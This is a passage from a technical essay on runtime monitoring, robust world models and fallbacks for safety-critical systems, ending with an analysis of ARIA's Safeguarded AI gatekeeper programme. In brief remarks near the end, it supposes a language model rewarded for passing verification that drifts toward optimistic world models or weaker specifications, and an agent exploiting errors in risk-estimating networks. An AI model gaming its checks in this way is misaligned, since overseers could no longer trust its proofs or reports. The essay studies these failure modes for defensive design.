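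An unrecorded factor may influence both the choice of action and its result. Suppose half of all floors are icy, but the ice isn't recorded. Human operators, who could see it, braked only on dry floors. Braking stops the robot 99% of the time on a dry floor and 50% of the time on an icy one. Braking then has a recorded success rate of 99%, but a fallback that brakes on every floor will succeed only 74.5% of the time. Engineers who relied on the record would set φ at 1%, although the fallback's true chance of failure is 25.5%.

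The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 that data like these give some information even without assumptions about hidden causes. When nobody braked, braking could have worked anywhere from never to every time, so its overall success rate is between 49.5% and 99.5%. The width of this range equals the share of occasions when nobody braked. For a fallback that nobody has ever used, the range is therefore 0 to 100%.

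Cornish and colleagues extend these bounds to sequences of actions and prove that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions. They use the bounds to refute simulations. For example, a simulation that predicted a 99.9% success rate for braking would be wrong, because that rate is outside the bounds. A prediction within the bounds may still be wrong, so the method cannot certify a simulation.

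An assumption monitor doesn't test the fallback either. The main controller may run under the monitor for months, but the robot brakes for the first time after the alarm. Two floors that differ only in how the brakes behave produce the same observations until then, so a long record without alarms is no evidence for a low φ. The alarm may even be evidence that the fallback is less safe, because whatever changed the floor may also have reduced the brakes' grip.

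A fallback can also do harm in a situation its designers didn't anticipate. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, and the car started moving again about 0.05 seconds after it had stopped. The pedestrian was still underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet before wheel slip made it stop. The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, and according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), it might have continued for up to 100 feet. One camera had part of her legs in view throughout, so the observations distinguished this situation from a side impact, and better software could have used them.

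### World models that lose the temperature

An engineer wrote the corrosion rate into the tank's model, where others can question it. A neural network that learns a world model from camera images has no variables written down in this way. It compresses the images into a *latent state*, a set of numbers, and predicts how these numbers will change. The latent state may omit a quantity that the images don't reveal.

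Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, and gave each a safety filter meant to lift the pan in time. With both kinds of image, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but with colour images alone it failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

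Ordinary accuracy figures would have hidden much of the problem. A simple classifier that used the colour images was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was too hot, largely because the wax was usually cool enough. Its score fell to 63% when safe and unsafe moments counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera recorded any spill but could not show beforehand whether the bottle held rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake once.

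Kim and colleagues then made the camera-only filter more cautious, so that it would let through only about 12% of spills. It intervened in 86% of test pours from full bottles, but also in 82% of those from empty ones. This pattern follows from the limit on monitors, because a filter that can't distinguish two situations has to intervene about equally often in both. With the touch sensor, the filter intervened just as often for full bottles but in only 40% of pours from empty ones.

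For the wax, the colour model had to predict infrared images during training, although it received only colour images in use. Its filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the colour images contained no more information about the temperature than before. The filter had learned that lifting the pan helps but not when to lift it, and it acted earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared images.

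Sometimes the sensors record a hazard but the model discards it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a way that matters for safety. A model trained on reward may merge them. A monitor could then still tell them apart from the raw sensor data, but not from the model's latent state. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration of the model's probabilities can't recover a hazard the model doesn't represent at all.

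### More sensors, and sensors that fail together

A thickness gauge on the tank would make the two corrosion rates distinguishable, provided it can measure the damage reliably. For the refinery, the CSB advised against relying on inspection because the cracks are microscopic, often confined to one spot, and hard even for specialists to identify. It recommended steels with more chromium and molybdenum, which resist this kind of attack. Safety then depends much less on the hidden quantity, so nobody has to measure it.

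Additional sensors also help less if one cause can disable several of them. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, for a check flight. At cruising altitude, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, stopped moving. Water had entered at least two of the three sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft, and it later froze, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigators' final report. The two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the website Code7700. These readings were almost identical and normal for cruise, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. If the third sensor had started to show a different angle, a majority vote would have rejected the only correct reading. The crew later tested the system that should prevent a stall and lost control. All seven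 people on board died, according to the French investigators' summary, BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two redundant components that each fail with probability at most 1/n fail together with probability at most 1/n², but only if the failures are independent. Even a rare common cause can make joint failure much more likely. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 missions and 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail about once in 20,000 missions instead of once in a million.

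In cars, a single fault outside the sensors can affect the data from several of them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that software which combines camera, laser and radar data often assumes that the sensors degrade independently. This is reasonable when sunlight blinds the camera, since the radar still works. But a software fault can delay or freeze data before the system combines it, and a calibration error can shift everything a sensor reports while the sensor appears to work normally. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers instead of the number of sensors.

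A monitor that shares its inputs with the controller has the same weakness. If a faulty camera makes the controller classify a blocked road as clear, a monitor that uses the same camera will not detect the error. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) therefore gives the monitor of an automated vehicle a separate perception path, possibly one without AI. Designers usually bar such monitors from using the outputs of the learned component they check. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues relax this rule because monitors that work alone perform poorly, and they derive conditions under which using those outputs preserves the safety guarantee.

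*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* proves that if an attacker can falsify up to q measurement channels, a monitor can guarantee safety without needless interruptions only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be recovered after losing any 2q channels. Independent channels also need a rule for choosing between them when they disagree. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that voting and handover between redundant systems add their own failure modes, which research on the algorithms tends to neglect.

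### Deliberate tests

Probing means taking actions whose results differ between environments that ordinary operation can't distinguish. The tank's owner can fill it with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level. The pressure a wall can withstand is roughly proportional to its thickness. If the wall bursts at 4 mm under working pressure, it must be more than 6 mm thick to survive the test. If the wall thins by 0.5 mm a year, a tank that passes is safe for another four years.

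The robot can test its brakes in a similar way. Cornish and colleagues note that randomizing actions removes hidden common causes. If a coin flip determines when the robot brakes, the ice can't influence when it brakes. About 300 successful stops in a row would then support a φ of 1%, by the same 3/N rule used for error-free steps.

That result applies only to the floors tested. It doesn't show how the brakes will work on the floor that eventually triggers the alarm, where the fallback has to work. Tests under those conditions would be the most informative, but a failed one could cause the harm that the fallback should prevent. The crew at Perpignan lost control during a test of this kind at a relatively low altitude.

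### A proof for every model that fits the data

If several models are consistent with the data, a proof can try to cover them all. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) calls data *informative* for a property if every system consistent with the data has that property. An earlier paper, *Data informativity* (2019), applies the idea to control by looking for a single controller that works for every consistent system.

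The tank's pressure readings don't establish whether it is safe, because they are consistent with both 0.1 mm and 0.5 mm of corrosion a year. *Weak and Strong Data Informativity with Structural Priors for System Analysis* (2026) calls such data only *weakly* informative, meaning that at least one possible tank that fits the readings is safe. If none were safe, the readings would prove that the real tank is dangerous.

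To get a useful proof, engineers have to exclude the worst tanks on other grounds. Suppose laboratory tests show that this steel never loses more than 0.5 mm a year. The proof can then guarantee, without a thickness gauge, that every remaining tank lasts at least 12 years. A measurement can extend the guarantee. If the wall is still 9.5 mm thick after five years, the tank will last at least another 11. Without measurements, the owner has to retire every tank after 12 years, including those that would have lasted 60.

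The guarantee now depends on the 0.5 mm limit, which the pressure readings can't show to be wrong. The Nelson curve for carbon steel was a limit of this kind, drawn just below the conditions at which companies had reported damage. The 2016 edition of the industry's standard listed 13 new failures below the curve.

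## Proving safety for a whole set of world models instead

A monitor with a fallback can act only after the model has gone wrong. Engineers can avoid some of that delay by proving safety for every model in a set, because an error that stays inside the set doesn't need detecting. For example, a proof covering every corrosion rate up to 0.5 mm a year protected the tank's owner for 12 years without a thickness gauge. But such a proof has to hold in the worst case, which gets worse as the set grows.

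### Finding the worst case

The robot's band is a simple case of an *interval Markov decision process*, a robust model that sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each transition. Such models are always *rectangular*, meaning that the probabilities for one state-action pair can vary independently of those for another. In other *robust Markov decision processes*, they may depend on each other.

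*Robust value iteration* calculates the worst case by repeated updates. For the robot on its line of cells, let V(x) be the current estimate of the highest chance of falling from cell x. At the start, V is 1 at the drop and 0 everywhere else. Each update then sets

new V(x) = the largest value of p · V(x + 1) + (1 − p) · V(x − 1) for p between 0.65 and 0.85.

The first update raises V(1) to 0.35. The second raises V(2) to 0.35 × 0.35, about 0.12, and the third raises V(1) to 0.65 × 0.12 + 0.35, about 0.43. After n updates, V(x) is the highest possible chance of falling within n steps. For cell 6, it stays at zero until the sixth update, when it becomes 0.18%, and then climbs towards 2.4%. Because V(x) approaches the answer from below, stopping early understates the risk. Suilen, Badings and colleagues list variants of value iteration that address this inaccuracy, including interval iteration,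 which also approaches the answer from above.

With only two outcomes, nature simply makes the worse one as likely as possible. With more, it has to share out the probability. Suppose the robot at cell 3 can also stay where it is. The limits are 0.60 to 0.80 for a forward step, 0.05 to 0.25 for staying and 0.10 to 0.30 for a slip, and the current values of V for cells 4, 3 and 2 are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.30. Give every outcome its lower limit first. That uses up 0.75 and leaves 0.25. The most dangerous outcome, the slip, takes 0.20 of this and reaches its upper limit. Staying gets the last 0.05, and the forward step keeps its minimum. The new value for cell 3 is

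0.30 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.08 = 0.153.

The same procedure tells the monitors of Kurečka and colleagues how far to scale down a bet to make it fair.

For rectangular sets in general, as for the robot's 2.4% bound, letting the probabilities vary from step to step does not change the worst case.

### What width costs

The table shows the robot's proved bound for five sets of success probabilities. The last column gives the average time the best bet against the headwind takes to raise an alarm at the 5% level. In the headwind, forward moves succeed with probability 0.55.

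| Success probabilities covered | Proved chance of falling | Steps to an alarm in the headwind |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.75 | 0.14% | 32 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 2.4% | 141 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 8.1% | 582 |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | 23% | no alarm needed |

The widest set includes the headwind, so its bound holds from the first step without any monitor. But an owner who can accept a 1% risk learns from this bound only that the robot isn't good enough. A wider set is also harder for the monitor to refute. If a set almost includes the headwind, its bound is high and the monitor takes hundreds of steps to detect the wind.

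None of this makes the robot safer, because it always tries to move forward, whatever the proof assumes. A set of models changes behaviour only if engineers use it to choose the policy. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) describes a drone that can take a short route between obstacles or a longer one through open space. The short route is safe in light wind, but a policy that also has to work in strong wind always takes the longer one.

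Rectangular sets can also make the bound too pessimistic. Suppose the robot has to cross two identical lines that face opposite ways, with the same wind over both. The wind is against it on one line and behind it on the other, so its total chance of falling is about 23%. A rectangular set allows the wind to differ between the lines, so the worst case is a headwind on both, and the bound rises to 41%.

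### Sets learned from data

Experts can sometimes set the limits, as with the corrosion rate. Otherwise engineers can estimate them from trials. Suppose the robot makes 1,100 trial moves, 100 from each of the cells 1 to 11, and 75% succeed in every cell. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability, gives a margin of

√(log(2/γ) / (2N))

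for N moves, where γ is the allowed chance that the true probability lies outside the interval. If the success probability is the same in every cell, the engineers can pool all 1,100 moves. With γ at 1%, the margin is 0.049 and the proved chance of falling is 0.6%.

If they treat each cell separately, each interval is based on only 100 moves. They must also divide the 1% chance of error among the eleven cells to have 99% confidence that all the intervals are correct. With the same data, the margin grows to 0.196 and the proved chance of falling rises to 21%.

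Pooling requires the probabilities to be equal, but weaker connections also help. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, consider a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. The chance of successful communication varies with the rover's position in a known way, but always depends on the same two unknown reliabilities. Each interval learned at one position therefore restricts the reliabilities, and so restricts the probabilities at other positions, including those the rover has never visited. Calculating the worst case for such a connected set is very hard in general, so Schnitzer and colleagues let the reliabilities differ between positions, provided the values at each position fit all the data. The resulting set is larger than necessary but still contains the true model with the stated confidence, and in their experiments it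 gave substantially tighter estimates than ordinary intervals.

Sometimes no values fit all the intervals. Suppose the engineers assume that a wind of strength w lowers the robot's success probability to 0.75 − w in one direction and raises it to 0.75 + w in the other. If trials give an interval of 0.50 to 0.60 in both directions, no value of w fits both. The cause may be something else, such as an oily floor. If the assumed structure were right, the probability of an empty set would be at most the error probability allowed for the intervals, so an empty set is evidence against the structure. The engineers would have missed this conflict if they had treated each direction's interval separately.

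All these confidence levels assume that the environment doesn't change between the trials and deployment. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, developed intervals that can recover from a change. Each interval has a strength, which is a range for the number of earlier observations it counts as. Suppose the interval for the probability that a move succeeds is 0.65 to 0.85, with a strength of 50 to 100, and the robot makes another 100 moves. If 75 succeed, the data agree with the interval, so the old limits count as 100 observations and the new interval is 0.70 to 0.80. If only 55 succeed, the data conflict with the interval, so the old limits count as only 50 observations and the new interval is 0.58 to 0.65.

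That interval has moved toward the true value of 0.55 but still excludes it. The method converges to the truth if the environment stays the same for long enough, but it doesn't guarantee that the interval contains the truth at any particular time. In one experiment, the group swapped the probabilities of success and failure on a chain of 30 states after 100 to 100,000 runs. Of the methods it compared, only this one found the best policy both before and after the swap. The group left out the Hoeffding intervals because their guarantee is meaningless once the distribution changes.

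Schnitzer and colleagues' 2024 paper handles variation between environments by sampling them. Its main experiments used 300 environments to find a policy and another 300 to check it. The drone experiment showed with 99% confidence that the policy completes its task with probability at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of new environments. The true share of exceptions was about 0.3%. If the group had known each of the 300 environments exactly instead of learning it from recorded runs, the standard calculation would have given 1.5% instead of 2.7%. A figure like this could support the assumption that only one in a hundred of the delivery vehicle's missions violates its model, as long as future missions come from the same mix of environments as the sampled ones.

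### Weighing theories

A learned interval either includes or excludes each model, even though some models inside it fit the data much better than others. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead start from a list of theories. Each theory is a complete world model with a *prior weight*, the probability assigned to it before any data. Bayes' rule uses observations to update these into *posterior weights*. They aim to limit the chance of harm under the true theory without knowing which one it is.

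For independent observations from a fixed distribution, one method is to multiply each theory's posterior weight by the chance of harm it predicts and pick the theory with the largest product. A theorem guarantees that, after enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance this theory predicts, but it doesn't give the amount of data needed.

The other main bound allows the observations to depend on one another and holds at all times. The method ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of itself and all theories above it. If c is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set. The highest chance of harm that any theory in the set predicts is then an upper bound on the true chance of harm.

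For the robot, suppose the prior weights are 90% for a calm floor, 5% for a headwind and 5% for a wind from behind. To keep a true headwind in the set with 95% probability, c must be below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The set includes the headwind at first, so the bound is 23%. If the floor is calm, the headwind typically drops out after about 36 steps, or three trips, and the bound falls to 0.14%. A fixed band of probabilities could not both cover a headwind and give this lower bound when the floor is calm.

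The bound stays high if the wind may start later. A theory that the headwind starts at the next step fits the record so far exactly as well as the calm theory does, so no record can count against it. If c is small enough to keep that theory in the set, the bound never falls.

The method also requires the list to include the true theory, with a known lower bound on its prior weight. If the list contains only the calm floor and the wind from behind, a robot in a headwind will become confident that the floor is calm, because that theory is the closer of the two. The bound will then be 0.14% while the true chance is 23%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that theories covering only part of the world might remove the need for one fully correct theory, but leave this to future work.

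They tested the bounds in a game with ten options and 1,024 theories about the rewards, in which a reward above a threshold counted as an explosion. The program could not choose options whose estimated chance of explosion was too high. With c close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare but it earned little reward. Explosions became frequent with c close to 1, because the program seldom rejected anything. Since every theory had the same prior weight, the theorem with δ at 5% requires c to be below 0.00005, which is well within the range where the program rejected almost everything.

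Risk can accumulate when a system checks only one action at a time, even if it knows the true theory. A version that knew the true theory still had frequent explosions when it accepted any action with an explosion risk of up to 10%. Over 25 such actions, the chance of at least one explosion can reach 93%.

### Estimating risk with a learned set

A monitor can also use a set of models to warn of danger rather than model errors. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) consider an aircraft that approaches a runway and can see the vehicles on the ground only through imperfect cameras. Their monitor uses an interval *hidden Markov model*, a set of models in which the true state is hidden and the sensors give uncertain information about it. From the readings so far, the monitor calculates the chance of a violation within a fixed number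 of steps and reports the highest value from any model in the set. If the set contains the true model, this value is never lower than the one an ideal monitor would calculate from the true probabilities.

The group learns the limits from simulated runs, using the adaptable intervals of Suilen, Parker and colleagues. It then compares the highest and lowest risk that the set gives for sample records. Where the two are far apart, it simulates more runs that resemble those records, which adds data where the monitor's risk estimate is least certain.

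In a test with two robots that had to avoid each other, a monitor that used single estimated probabilities understated the risk for almost half of the records, but the interval monitor almost never did. The interval monitor did understate the risk in a board game when the learner lacked some of the variables that mattered. On the two largest problems, with about 11,000 and 22,000 states, all the learned monitors' outputs were far from the ideal ones. The interval monitor was also slower. In one test, it took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the monitor that used single probabilities.

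This monitor bases its warnings only on its learned set of world models. If a new wind takes the environment outside that set's intervals, the monitor keeps calculating risks from them and has no test for whether they still apply.

### Where a set helps more than a monitor

Wide sets are most useful for the harms that monitors handle worst. A monitor can rarely warn of the flawed axle before it breaks, but a proof can cover every break rate up to 0.0001 per step. The proof guarantees only that the chance of a break is at most 63% over 10,000 steps, but over 100 steps the chance is at most 1%, so engineers could replace the axle every 100 steps. Weighing theories helps less here, because after 10,000 steps without a break, the odds that the axle is flawed are still 37% of what they were at the start.

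Sets can also cover harm that the observations never reveal. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that correctly predicts harm with one that predicts only whether the system *records* harm. While the recording works, both fit the data equally well and the ratio of their weights doesn't change. With a small enough c, both stay in the set, and the more pessimistic one determines the bound. The same is true of theories about the tank's wall, but the set can include fast corrosion only if the owner has thought of it.

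Calculating a worst case takes more computation than placing a bet. For rewards that count less the later they come, Pérez (2026) proves in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that if linear inequalities define a rectangular set, a computer can check a given policy against it in polynomial time. This means that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. Deciding whether a good enough policy exists is at least as hard as solving parity games, a type of two-player game for which no polynomial-time method was known when Pérez wrote. If the set ties the probabilities of different states together, even checking a given policy is NP-hard. Bengio and colleagues list estimating posterior weights and searching for the most worrying plausible theory as open problems. They propose using neural networks for this, but warn that an agent might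 learn to exploit the networks' errors.

### A moderate set with a monitor at its edge

Engineers can combine the two approaches by proving safety for the conditions they expect and monitoring for anything else. How well this works depends on how wide a range of conditions they treat as expected. Suppose the robot's monitor starts each trip with a wealth of 1, makes the best bet against the headwind and can still stop the robot at cell 1. If the monitor tests the exact value 0.75, the robot falls without an alarm only when it slides straight to the drop, which happens in 0.8% of trips in the headwind. Falls without an alarm rise to 7.4% of trips if the monitor tests the band from 0.70 to 0.80, and to 18% for 0.65 to 0.85. With the band from 0.60 to 0.90, the monitor prevents almost none of the falls.

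The single value does best here, but its 5% false-alarm limit applies only if the success probability is at least 0.75. At 0.70, the chance of ever raising an alarm could reach 25%, and at 0.65 an alarm is eventually certain. A band that contains the ordinary floors keeps the limit at 5% for all of them.

Engineers can widen the set in some directions without changing the bound. The robot's proof never uses the upper limit, for example, so they can raise that limit to 1, which keeps the harmless wind from behind inside the set. They can find such directions by widening one limit at a time and checking whether the bound changes.

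The acceptable risk limits how far the set can extend in the harmful direction. If the proved chance of falling must be at most 1%, the lower limit on the chance that a move succeeds must be at least 0.683. The engineers then need evidence that ordinary floors stay above this limit. If 75% of trial moves succeed, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is above 0.683 after about 330 moves, and 99.9% confidence after about 760. Raising the lower limit toward the success rate on ordinary floors would give earlier alarms but leave less room for floors that nobody has tried.

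If some ordinary floors have a success probability of only 0.65, no width meets both requirements and the engineers have to change the system. Starting the robot at cell 8, with the goal still six cells ahead, would reduce the bound for 0.65 from 2.4% to 0.7%.

The right width also depends on the hazard. A slow drift on a long line can stay outside the set if the monitor will detect it well before the robot gets near the drop. The monitor can't protect against a flawed axle or a thinning wall in this way, so the set has to include the worst credible value for each, even if that makes the bound much higher.

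## Runtime checks in guaranteed safe AI and ARIA's gatekeeper

Robust models, assumption monitors and fallbacks come mainly from research on robots, vehicles and other control systems. Two related proposals would use them to make advanced AI safe: the framework that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI, and Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Both include runtime checks but describe them in much less detail than they describe models and proofs.

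### What the framework asks for

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the world model by how much safety each would provide if engineers could make it work.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have proposed |
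| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

They ask that people be able to audit the world model, or its relevant parts, or monitor it at run time, because the designers' assumptions may not always hold. An audit before deployment can find mistakes, but it can't detect later changes in the world.

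Whether a monitor can test a model depends little on the model's level. A betting monitor needs only predicted probabilities, which a Level 1 simulator can supply. The level matters more after an alarm, because engineers can look through an audited causal model for the assumption that failed, such as one about tyre grip, while an opaque simulator offers little help. For human behaviour, the framework suggests a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, so a monitor can detect only behaviour outside that set.

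Only one of the paper's eight example applications, the self-driving car, has a monitor of the world model. The model is a set of scenarios covering other road users, the road, the weather and the car's own components. The monitor checks whether the drive still fits these scenarios and, if not, should "predictively take backup action". The car can act in advance when it detects a condition ahead, such as fog further down the road. But it can detect a patch of invisible ice only from how it has already moved, as with the environment checks in *ModelPlex*.

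Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling an AI system when there are signs that its world model is inaccurate. They also want a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state, because some systems, such as the controller of a car on the road, can't be switched off safely. They overstate the protection when they write that disabling the AI would ensure that no unaccounted-for risk remains, because harm can occur before the signs appear. They also don't specify a test, a false-alarm level or a limit on detection delay.

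They also propose approving a system for a limited period. Unless someone verifies it again by then, it shuts down or enters a safe mode. The proof then has to cover only a short period, which makes it easier to find.

### The gatekeeper as a sequence

Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's programme, set out its original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The plan's central idea was a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that lets an autonomous agent act only within agreed limits. The most capable AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification. The models would also train an easily verified controller and search for a safety proof. A small, formally verified program would then check the proof.

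These parts fit into a cycle, although the plan doesn't present them as one. Suppose the AI is used to balance an electricity grid, one of the candidate applications. Experts model supply and demand, and the AI produces a controller with a proof that it is unlikely to overload a line during the next day. Months after the controller goes into operation, many households have installed solar panels that the model doesn't include, and the meter readings no longer fit the model. A backup controller takes over, engineers add the panels to the model, and the AI looks for a new proof.

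Two ARIA calls for proposals, both titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), add some detail. One is addressed to software and interface teams and the other to a future machine-learning organisation. The table shows how fully these calls and the original plan specified each step.

| Step | What the plans specified | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A common language for many kinds of model; human audits | How accurate the model must be |
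| Proof | Several kinds of certificate; a verified proof checker | Whether the result is a strict bound or an estimate |
| Deployment | A guarantee for a limited period; a collective decision on each release | The length of the period |
| Observation check | Its purpose, to compare incoming data with the model | The test, its false-alarm level and its delay |
| Fallback | A backup policy with stronger guarantees in more situations | Whether an alarm about the model activates it |
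| Repair | Version control for models; an interface for updating them | How to find the cause of a mismatch |
| New proof | Software that checks controllers and returns counterexamples | When the old proof stops counting |

The proof need not be conclusive, because Dalrymple also allowed risk estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only as computation grows without limit. Dalrymple and colleagues place such methods at Level 7 in their ranking of verifiers, below the Level 8 needed for strong guarantees. With such an estimate, the ε in the end-to-end bound would itself be uncertain.

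A fast verifier and an assumption monitor would run alongside the controller. The verifier would check the controller's decisions against the world model. On the grid, it would calculate the power flows without the new solar panels, so it might approve a plan that overloads a line. The monitor would compare the model with the meter readings, so it could detect the panels. Dalrymple wanted the monitor to focus on the quantities that matter to the safety proof, as the certificate monitors of Giacobbe and colleagues do.

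The backup policy takes over when verification of the main policy fails, but the plan doesn't connect this switch to the monitor's alarm. If the verifier's model is outdated, the main policy might still pass verification and stay in control. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for application projects, mentions "run-time monitoring and interventions" but doesn't describe the interventions.

ARIA assigned the monitor to the interface teams as one of six example tasks. It planned to judge their work by user reviews of its relevance, usefulness and performance, and set no target for missed violations or detection delay. This approach suits a display that helps human operators notice anomalies. But if an operator has to read the alarm and decide what to do, that adds to the switching time.

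### How the programme changed

The machine-learning organisation was to receive £18 million and develop the backup policy, among other things. ARIA stopped the selection in 2025, close to the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the capabilities the organisation was meant to develop. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would not have selected any applicant.

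ARIA then dropped the second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects were allowed to finish, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The second round was supposed to produce deployable products or real pilot deployments by the end of 2027. The programme thus lost both the team responsible for the backup policy and the deployments in which engineers could have tried out the whole sequence.

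In May 2026, the new programme director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The original plan had relied on this consensus, reasoning that AI developers and governments might agree to use powerful AI only inside gatekeepers if they saw that gatekeepers worked and were profitable. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

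Runtime monitoring is still among the interface tasks, where Ammann describes it as "defense-in-depth", an additional layer of protection. For physical systems, she also describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller with a certificate for their combined behaviour. This goal is much more demanding, because an additional layer can be useful even if nobody knows how often it misses a violation, while the certificate needs limits on the detection delay, the harm that can occur during that delay and the failure of the backup. The revised plan gives no numbers for these limits.

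The programme's web page reports no test of such a monitor. It features a supply-chain project whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of their processes. The University of Oxford describes another funded project that builds on certificate synthesis, the automatic search for functions like the one that bounds the robot's chance of falling. These projects can supply models and certificates for a monitor to test.

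The move to cybersecurity reverses an earlier choice. In 2024, ARIA set verified software aside because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. It also noted that software needs only a simplified gatekeeper, whose world model is implicit in the logic of the specification. The programme now provides £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

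Proofs about software depend on assumptions about the world, such as what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A monitor can check that a program's inputs have the required form, but it may not recognize an attack that bypasses the inputs. Trying to break into a system before deployment can reveal some of these gaps. According to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice about the cybersecurity funding, a separate team will use AI tools to attack the funded products.

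### Agents that revise their own world models

In ARIA's plans, people repair the world model with the help of AI. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that repair their own world models. The paper is a research agenda without experiments. Its example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not hit workers or other robots.

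The robot learns a world model and keeps estimating how far the model is from reality. If the robot has trained mainly in one corridor, the model may predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe, even though forklifts drive there. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified. If traffic changes and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier can reject risky changes to the policy or send the robot to collect more data.

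When the robot encounters something new, such as a blocked corridor, a large language model revises the specification and writes a new world model as a program. A verification tool checks the program against the specification and returns counterexamples, which the language model uses to correct the program. The robot then acts using the new model, and its observations start the next round.

This describes the repair more concretely than ARIA does, but the verification tool compares the program with the specification, not with the warehouse. A program that leaves out the forklifts would pass more easily than one that includes them. Delgrange also suggests training the language model with rewards for programs that pass. This could encourage optimistic models unless the reward also depends on how well the programs predict new observations. Revising the specification carries a similar risk, because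 a weaker specification is easier to meet. Under ARIA's plans, people audit both the model and the specification.

For changes to the policy, Delgrange points to a stricter rule from existing research. The agent keeps a set of models that fit its data and accepts a new policy only if that policy is certifiably better than the old one under every model in the set. If the set contains the true model, an error in another model can't cause the agent to accept a bad policy. However, the rule guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the old one. It also needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to large problems.

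### What an expiry date adds

With only a monitor, the main controller stays in charge until there is enough evidence against its model, whereas under a time limit it loses control unless someone produces a new proof. The time limit can end exposure to errors that no monitor would detect, if the renewal includes an inspection that finds them.

Suppose the delivery vehicle from the end-to-end bound has no monitor but stops every 50 steps for an inspection that detects any violation. It then spends at most 50 steps outside the model, each with at most a 0.0001 chance of harm, so the exposure term is at most 0.5%. That is lower than the 0.67% with a monitor that takes 67 steps on average from the violation to the switch.

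A very short approval period can make part of the model unnecessary. The robot moves at most one cell per step, so in five steps from cell 6 it can't go back further than cell 1, whatever the wind. Approving five steps is therefore safe without any assumption about slips. At each renewal, the verifier reads the robot's position and approves one step fewer than the number of cells to the drop. At cell 1 it approves none, and the robot brakes. This works like the geofence and depends on the same conditions.

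Time limits add little if renewal brings no new information. If the operator renews the approval of the vehicle with the flawed axle every 100 steps but never inspects or replaces the axle, the total risk stays the same. A shorter period raises (1 − η)^n for that period but not the product over all periods.

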